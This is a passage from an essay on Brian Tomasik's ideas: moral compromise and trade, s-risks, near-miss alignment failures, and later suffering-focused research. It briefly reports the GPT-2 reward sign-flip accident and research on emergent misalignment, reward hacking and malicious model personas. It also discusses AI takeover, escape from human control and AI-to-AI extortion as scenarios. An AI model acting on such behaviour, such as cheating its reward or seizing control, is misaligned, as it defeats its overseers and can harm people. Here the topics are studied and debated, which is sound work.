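A guaranteed share is better than a gamble only if the guarantee can be trusted, and Tomasik admits that all these trades depend on reliable ways to make and keep agreements. Peaceful societies have contracts and courts for this, but he calls AI development a "wild west" where such mechanisms are much harder to arrange, especially once one faction has won and faces no opposition. He calls for urgent research on the problem but doesn't offer a solution.

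He also concedes that the race to build the first general AI amounts to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. He gives an example in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), in which two clubs promote rival text editors at a fair. An hour spent organizing the fair brings each club 10 signups, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 and its rival none. Each club dislikes the other's editor, so it subtracts half a point for every signup its rival gets.

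| | Rival helps organize | Rival works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Club helps organize | 10 | −2.5 |
| Club works on its booth | 20 | 7.5 |

The table gives the first club's score. That club always gains 10 points by working on its booth, and the same is true of the other club, so both do that and finish with 7.5 instead of 10. But if the fair returns every year, each club can punish the other for defecting, which makes cooperation worthwhile.

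Tomasik replies that the AI race includes many earlier steps, such as gathering resources, where the sides can reward or punish each other. This is a fair point about the early stages, but he also says that repeated games favor cooperation most when they have no definite end. The race ends when one group takes control of everything, so a group that expects to win soon has little reason to fear retaliation.

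Distance also makes it hard to check whether everyone is keeping an agreement. Tomasik imagines a congress at the center of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Messages from the farthest regions would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take just as long to get back. The congress could send inspectors, but a cheating galaxy could destroy them. He thinks it would be easier to settle everything before the first probes leave, either by dividing up space or by agreeing on what all the probes will build. Each galaxy could also have a balance of factions able to keep one another in check. An agreement made at the start would require AI systems to keep the same goals for billions of years, which Tomasik considers very hard.

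### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Tomasik changed his mind about who deserved support because of the case for compromise. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he writes that he gave $12,000 a year from 2009 to 2013, the most that Microsoft would match. In 2009 he gave to the Singularity Institute, on condition that it spend the money on a topic closer to suffering than its usual work. He had doubts about the institute because it neglected animals, but he thought it was plausibly doing more good than harm.

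In 2010 and 2011 he came to fear the opposite. The institute wanted to prevent human extinction, and he wasn't sure that a "friendly" AI, one aligned with human values, would cause less suffering than a paperclip maximizer. He went back to funding Vegan Outreach, which encourages people to give up animal products.

By 2014 he endorsed donations to the institute again, under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Reducing Suffering's *my donations past and present*, he explains that MIRI's work on friendly AI could benefit all value systems through positive-sum compromise, a deal that leaves every side better off. He still did not know which kind of AI would cause less suffering, but he now saw friendly AI as a possible way to carry out such a compromise.

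Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Tomasik called this a step toward the best compromise among moral views. It would help suffering reducers only if the builders included suffering reducers' wishes and the AI gave those wishes real weight. He rated MIRI's likely effect as very positive but highly uncertain, and acknowledged that some of the ethics it promoted conflicted with reducing suffering. He planned to put most of his resources into his own research.

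He applied the same approach to space colonization, though he thought colonization would probably increase suffering. In the 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he suggested that suffering reducers accept other people's wish to settle space. In return, supporters of settlement would work to make it more humane instead of more likely. He presented this as a general rule of helping people with other values when this requires little sacrifice, and stopping if they do not reciprocate.

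### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested a bargain of this kind in 2008. He pointed out that donations to opposite sides of the gun control or abortion debate largely cancel out, and that the donors could instead agree to give some of the money to a cause they all support. Tomasik quotes the proposal in his 2013 essay and asks why nobody has carried it out. He suggests that each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, or that people may donate to show which side they are on.

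Ord (2015) developed the idea in *Moral Trade*, which defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. In one example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun-control charity, but both would prefer that the $2,000 went to Oxfam. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's money is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then see the two opposing donations as equivalent to a net $500 for her side, so she should agree if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her charity.

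Ord separates two problems of trust. People need to know that the others are keeping their promises, and receipts or a deposit can help with that. They also need to know that the others would not have done the same thing without the deal, which contracts cannot establish. For example, a robotics company might accept payment to give up a painful algorithm that it was about to replace anyway. Tomasik had mentioned this difficulty in 2014.

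One real attempt, a website called Repledge, failed for a different reason. In 2012 it planned to match donations to the Republicans and Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it shut down before making any trades. Ord presumes this was because of unresolved legal questions. He does not cite Tomasik, and the documented influence is that of Ord's 2008 proposal on Tomasik's essay.

### Cooperation without contact

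Tomasik clearly influenced the work of Caspar Oesterheld, who discussed his ideas at length with Tomasik and Shulman and thanked them both. Oesterheld (2017) asked in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* whether groups could cooperate without ever being able to communicate or check on each other.

He starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Without talking to each other, 20 players each choose either to give $2 to every other player or to take $5. If everyone takes, they get $5 each; if everyone gives, they get $38 each. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking. But if all 20 reason alike, a player who decides to give has good evidence that the others will give too. Hofstadter called this "superrationality". When he tried a version of the game on his friends, 14 of the 20 chose to take.

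Oesterheld extends this to a universe large enough to contain many distant beings who reason as we do but have different values. Suppose *n* such beings always make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit *b* for its own values, or a benefit *c* for each of *k* others picked at random. If they all help others, each being has a chance *k*/*n* of benefiting from any one of the *n* decisions, so it can expect a total of

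*n* · (*k*/*n*) · *c* = *kc*

Helping is therefore better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. A suffering reducer in a world with little suffering left might do more for her cause by creating happiness and art, because that would be evidence that distant art lovers are reducing suffering in their own worlds.

No one has to enforce this deal, which removes the main weakness of Tomasik's version. But it requires a very large universe, beings whose choices strongly match ours, some knowledge of what they value, and a disputed theory of rational choice. Oesterheld thinks the argument is weak between people on Earth, who mostly do not reason alike. For them, he recommends promoting ordinary cooperation and cites another of Tomasik's essays, *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, on how to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research says the work is not currently one of the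 center's priorities.

### Limits to the gains, and threats

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more hopeful about enforcement. It suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and negotiations very cheap. A minority that cares about digital minds could then pay a mostly indifferent majority to treat them well. In another example, people with ordinary tastes turn the Milky Way into their utopia while utilitarians take every other galaxy, and each group gets nearly everything it wants. The bibliography lists Ord's paper but nothing by Tomasik, so the similarity to his essay is not evidence of influence.

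Forethought expects much smaller gains from compromise between groups whose value rises in direct proportion to their resources, because each would usually want to use every galaxy in its own way. Such groups may also become more common. Very rich people will already have satisfied the wishes that take few resources to satisfy, and long reflection with AI advisers could lead others to such views. Tomasik's strongest case depends on diminishing returns, so it would then apply to fewer people.

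Tomasik's 2013 essay does not discuss extortion, which may be the most serious danger for people with his values. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals, and Alice, who does not, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he complies, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. A group known to give up resources to prevent suffering gives others a reason to threaten to cause it.

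Ord raises a mild version of this problem, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He replies that people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse overall. Against a serious threat, that would mean refusing to give in even when the other side was ready to carry it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk later made conflict between AI systems a research subject. Forethought thinks that if bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value. It recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, but is unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that could do so, or whether it would last.

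## 2013–2026: from the essays to research on s-risks

Tomasik's ideas about the far future reached other researchers mainly through an institute he helped start. In July 2013 he ran a Facebook poll to name an organization that would study future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The Foundational Research Institute began that month. He wrote on Reducing Suffering in 2014 that he was working with friends in Switzerland, so several of the people who built on his essays were colleagues. Their citations are weak evidence that he persuaded anyone outside his circle, though they are good evidence of where these colleagues got their ideas.

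### Defining s-risks

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the institute's case in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The institute is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. They defined s-risks as risks of events that cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", meaning large compared with all the future suffering that people could expect to influence. In a footnote, they wrote that Tomasik "essentially coined the term". They took most of their examples, including robot workers, scientific simulations and suffering subroutines, from his essay on astronomical suffering.

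They also distinguished s-risks from existential risks, which Bostrom had defined as threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Suppose an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so humanity would keep nearly all of its potential, but the event would still be an s-risk because of the amount of suffering it creates.

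Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose prizes are possible futures. Someone who thinks it takes 1,000 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering should favor preventing extinction only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is above 1,000. Some prominent effective altruists had privately put the ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought this far too high, but they accepted that if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, the ratio was probably greater than one, which would favor preventing extinction.

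They answer the charge of speculation by pointing out that only one of many bad scenarios has to come true. Ten independent scenarios with a 5 percent chance each would give a 40 percent chance of at least one. But these scenarios are not independent, because most of them require that machines can suffer.

The paper keeps Tomasik's policy of compromise. It recommends that people worried about s-risks concentrate on what could go wrong while working alongside those who want humanity to spread through space. It also warns about extortion.

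### The journal paper

Sotala and Gloor (2017) published the argument in the journal *Informatica* as *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. Their definition of an s-risk compares future suffering with all suffering on Earth so far, while the 2016 definition compared it with the rest of the future. A very large and mostly happy civilization could meet the 2017 definition if even a tiny fraction of its members lived in agony. The paper therefore uses separate terms for futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, either at some point in time or over the whole of history.

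Sotala and Gloor argue that people with many different value systems have reason to prevent s-risks. Those who hold rights-based views object to suffering that someone cannot escape, and those who value human flourishing object because minds in torment do not flourish. Prioritarians, who care most about helping the worst off, have an even stronger reason. Classical utilitarians would also rather avoid astronomical suffering, but might accept it in exchange for even more happiness. The paper makes a good case that nearly everyone has some interest in preventing s-risks, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone should put them first. Sotala and Gloor say that people with different values will disagree when reducing one risk increases another, and they recommend looking for work that avoids such trade-offs.

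"Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) credits Tomasik with the idea of suffering subroutines and takes two other routes to disaster from Bostrom. One is "mind crime", in which an AI runs simulations detailed enough to be conscious and mistreats the minds in them. The other is "flawed realization", in which an AI gets human values mostly right but with a flaw that drastically changes the result.

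The paper adds a way in which an AI with good intentions could come to use suffering subroutines. Bostrom had estimated that each second of delay in colonizing space means the loss of 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, spending a year designing robots that don't suffer would mean losing about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives. A classical utilitarian AI that took the estimate literally might send robots that suffer rather than accept the delay.

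Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They warn against making "reduce suffering" the fallback goal, because rival AIs could then create suffering to force concessions.

### Near misses

Tomasik returned to flawed alignment in a Reducing Suffering essay about near misses. By then his colleagues were also influencing him, as Pearce and Bostrom had earlier. He refers readers to Althaus's 2014 explanation of near misses and says that criticism from Tobias Baumann, another s-risk researcher, inspired a few sections.

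Human values are a tiny fraction of the goals a machine could have. An AI with goals far from human values would make something like paperclips, while one with goals close to human values might fill space with creatures that humans would sympathize with, but get something about their lives badly wrong.

Tomasik's simplest example, SignFlip, is an AI instructed to maximize *V*, a perfect description of what humanity values. A cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory, so the AI maximizes −*V* instead, filling every galaxy it can reach with torment and whatever else humans consider evil. Error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays, but people also make sign errors. Tomasik suggests having different teams specify the goal independently, and hopes the example is unrealistic.

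OpenAI researchers had a small accident of this kind in 2019, while training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed another term, which happened to keep the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The accident spoiled an experiment, and it doesn't show how likely a cosmic disaster is. But it had the structure Tomasik describes, in which a system produces what people dislike because a clear account of their dislikes was used with the wrong sign.

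In his other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, and it builds brains that are slightly abnormal and prone to depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the AI would cause it by accident instead of trying to produce as much as possible.

In some of these cases, promoting a value makes the future worse by that same value. If more people come to care about insects and the sign then flips, the AI will torment insects too. Tomasik gives a rough calculation to show how serious this could be for anyone who opposes suffering. Call the greatest possible amount of suffering 1, and suppose that by default the future would contain 10⁻⁶. Let *p* be the probability that an AI built to oppose suffering has its sign flipped. If all goes well, it reduces suffering to 0 at best. If the sign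 flips, suffering rises to 1. The expected amount is

*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 0 = *p*

so building opposition to suffering into the AI does more harm than good if *p* is above one in a million. Someone who wants more paperclips has no such problem. The universe contains hardly any paperclips now, so an AI that minimized them would take away very little.

The one-in-a-million threshold depends entirely on how much suffering the future is assumed to contain by default. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The calculation also compares an AI that opposes suffering with one that has no view of it. Ordinary human values already include a horror of torture, so reversing them would be catastrophic even if nobody had campaigned against suffering. Tomasik similarly argues that negative and classical utilitarianism have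 the same worst outcome, so replacing one with the other would not help in SignFlip. In MisconfiguredMinds, negative utilitarianism is safer because its followers would not ask for a universe full of happy minds.

Tomasik suspects that concern about suffering is quite positive, at least among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goals.

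The same reasoning applies to alignment research. With no research, the result is something like a paperclip maximizer, and the risk of a near miss is about zero. With perfect research, the AI does what humans want, and the risk is zero again. In between, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, so more research increases near-miss risk before the peak and reduces it after. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. He doesn't say where the peak is or which side of it we are on, so readers can't use the curve to decide whether to support more alignment research.

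It also leaves out every other source of suffering. An AI that built misconfigured minds might still have absorbed enough human values to avoid torture, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate creatures in agony if that was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create much less of it than humans would. Tomasik therefore does not think near misses are obviously the worst case overall, though he says something close to SignFlip could be so devastating that even a small probability would matter.

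Tomasik concludes that people worried about near misses should support research on avoiding them instead of trying to speed up or slow down alignment work in general. He points to Yudkowsky's proposal, which Sotala and Gloor had also discussed, to build an AI that never contains a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not single out anything worse than death.

### From suffering to conflict

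In March 2020, after moving to London, the institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its staff considered the old name "confusing and grandiose" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). They left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with charity or activism on present-day causes. The center had also hired a research director, Jesse Clifton, and published an agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems. The subject is close to Tomasik's case for compromise, but the center did not credit anyone with the idea in its announcement. The documented connection is that Tomasik co-founded the organization and still advises it.

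One of the center's two current subjects is the "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AI systems that would fight if negotiations failed could agree beforehand to accept the result of a simulated war instead. They could then bargain exactly as before, but a breakdown would destroy nothing. This would reduce the damage from extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the center published a new agenda on the subject in April 2026, but very limited staff time is holding back progress.

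The center also studies malicious "personas" in language models, which are groups of traits such as spitefulness and sadism. Its researchers helped write the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad behavior becomes malicious in general. They also led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly request the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it otherwise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI followed up the first finding and that Anthropic found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. This is the center's clearest effect on mainstream AI research. But the work is useful to anyone who wants well-behaved models, so other laboratories' interest in it doesn't mean that they have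 accepted Tomasik's arguments about suffering.

### Doubts from inside the field

Some of the most serious doubts about s-risk research come from people who did it. In January 2025, Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless" about whether efforts to reduce s-risks lower or raise total expected suffering. The center's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. The new leaders said they took the problem seriously but wanted the work to continue. Clifton began working part-time on animal welfare grants, though he was not confident that this work avoids the same objection.

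The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* replies that although nobody can trace the effects of an action over millions of years, some events could lock in conditions for a very long time, such as the rise of an AI that protects its own goals. People would then need to predict only how their actions affect that event. The guide admits that it may still be very hard to tell which locked-in state would lead to more suffering. This admission is significant because Tomasik himself compared rogue and human-inspired AI and found the result too close to call.

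Tomasik has responded to the uncertainty by dividing his support. In a note from June 2022, he ranked the Center for Reducing Suffering first for reducing long-run suffering, slightly ahead of the Center on Long-Term Risk, because it needed money more. He advises both organizations, but he planned to give his own wealth to animal welfare over time, to avoid feeling that he was "possibly wasting my life on excessive speculation". His favorite charity was the Humane Slaughter Association. He preferred improving the treatment of farm animals to reducing meat consumption, because he did not know whether eating less meat would increase or reduce the suffering of wild animals.

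The Center for Reducing Suffering focuses more on building a movement than on studying AI systems. It runs an introductory fellowship, publishes research on suffering-focused ethics, and planned to release a book by Magnus Vinding in early 2026. Individual donors provide all its funding. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. The Center on Long-Term Risk was seeking $400,000 at about the same time.

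### Why extinction usually comes first

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major world problems, takes s-risks seriously but does not rank them highest. Hilton (2022) estimated in its profile *‘S-risks’* that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working on them. The profile rates the problem "sometimes recommended". Its reading list includes Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering, which is direct evidence that his work reached beyond his own institutions. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) lists s-risks among the "emerging priorities", which the organization considers more speculative. They were still in that category in late 2026, when 80,000 Hours listed loss of control over AI first among its core problems.

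80,000 Hours' main reason is that it guesses outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. It also knows of fewer good opportunities to work on them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, however, Sotala said that some people at the Foundational Research Institute thought extreme suffering might be more probable than extinction. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A huge, mostly happy civilization could contain more suffering than all of Earth's history and still be much better than extinction. It would count as an s-risk under the 2017 definition, but not as the kind of outcome that 80,000 Hours considers very unlikely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide also accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

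How much the lower probability matters depends on one's ethical views. If an outcome is a hundredth as likely as extinction, it must be more than a hundred times as bad to be worse in expectation. Someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh torture will easily accept that it is, but a classical utilitarian who expects a very happy future will not, because extinction would prevent all that happiness.

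The replies that don't depend on a suffering-focused view are about what extra effort can achieve. Because so few people work on s-risks, the best opportunities may still be available. Althaus and Gloor also argue that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than achieving a utopia, which requires almost everything to go right. Both points are plausible, but neither answers Clifton, who doubts that anyone can tell which actions would make the worst futures less likely.

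Another argument for putting survival first is that people who survive can keep thinking about ethics and correct their mistakes. The guide replies that in futures with s-risks, human values often no longer determine what happens, for example because an AI has taken control. Even if people stayed in charge, settlements in distant galaxies might be too far apart to coordinate. This reply is strongest against efforts that only keep humanity alive, since preventing an AI takeover would also keep human values in control.

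Work to reduce s-risks need not compete with work to prevent human extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that reducing s-risks raises the average value of humanity's possible futures, whether or not anyone also wants to make survival more likely.

### Proposals for AI governance

*The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, a recent proposal from the Center for Reducing Suffering, calls for a field that would examine whether existing AI policy ideas, such as testing AI systems or restricting their use, also reduce suffering. The field would rank problems by their scale, how solvable they are and how little attention they get. It would give more attention to animals, possible artificial minds and the long-term future.

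In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) are particularly concerned about an AI that escapes human control but faithfully follows society's present values, which could make factory farming or similar practices permanent. They want policymakers and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep humans responsibly in control and cooperate internationally. Tomasik worried in 2014 that an AI with human values might cause more suffering than a rogue one, but the resemblance alone does not show that they took the idea from him. Both proposals are at an early stage, and neither comes with a tested way to measure suffering in an AI system, which a regulator would need before requiring companies to report it.

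AI companies have begun to consider the welfare of their own systems. Kyle Fish became Anthropic's first model welfare officer, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to its podcast interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. More than a decade earlier, Tomasik was asking whether programs could suffer, but so were other philosophers, and there is no documented link between Anthropic's program and his essays.
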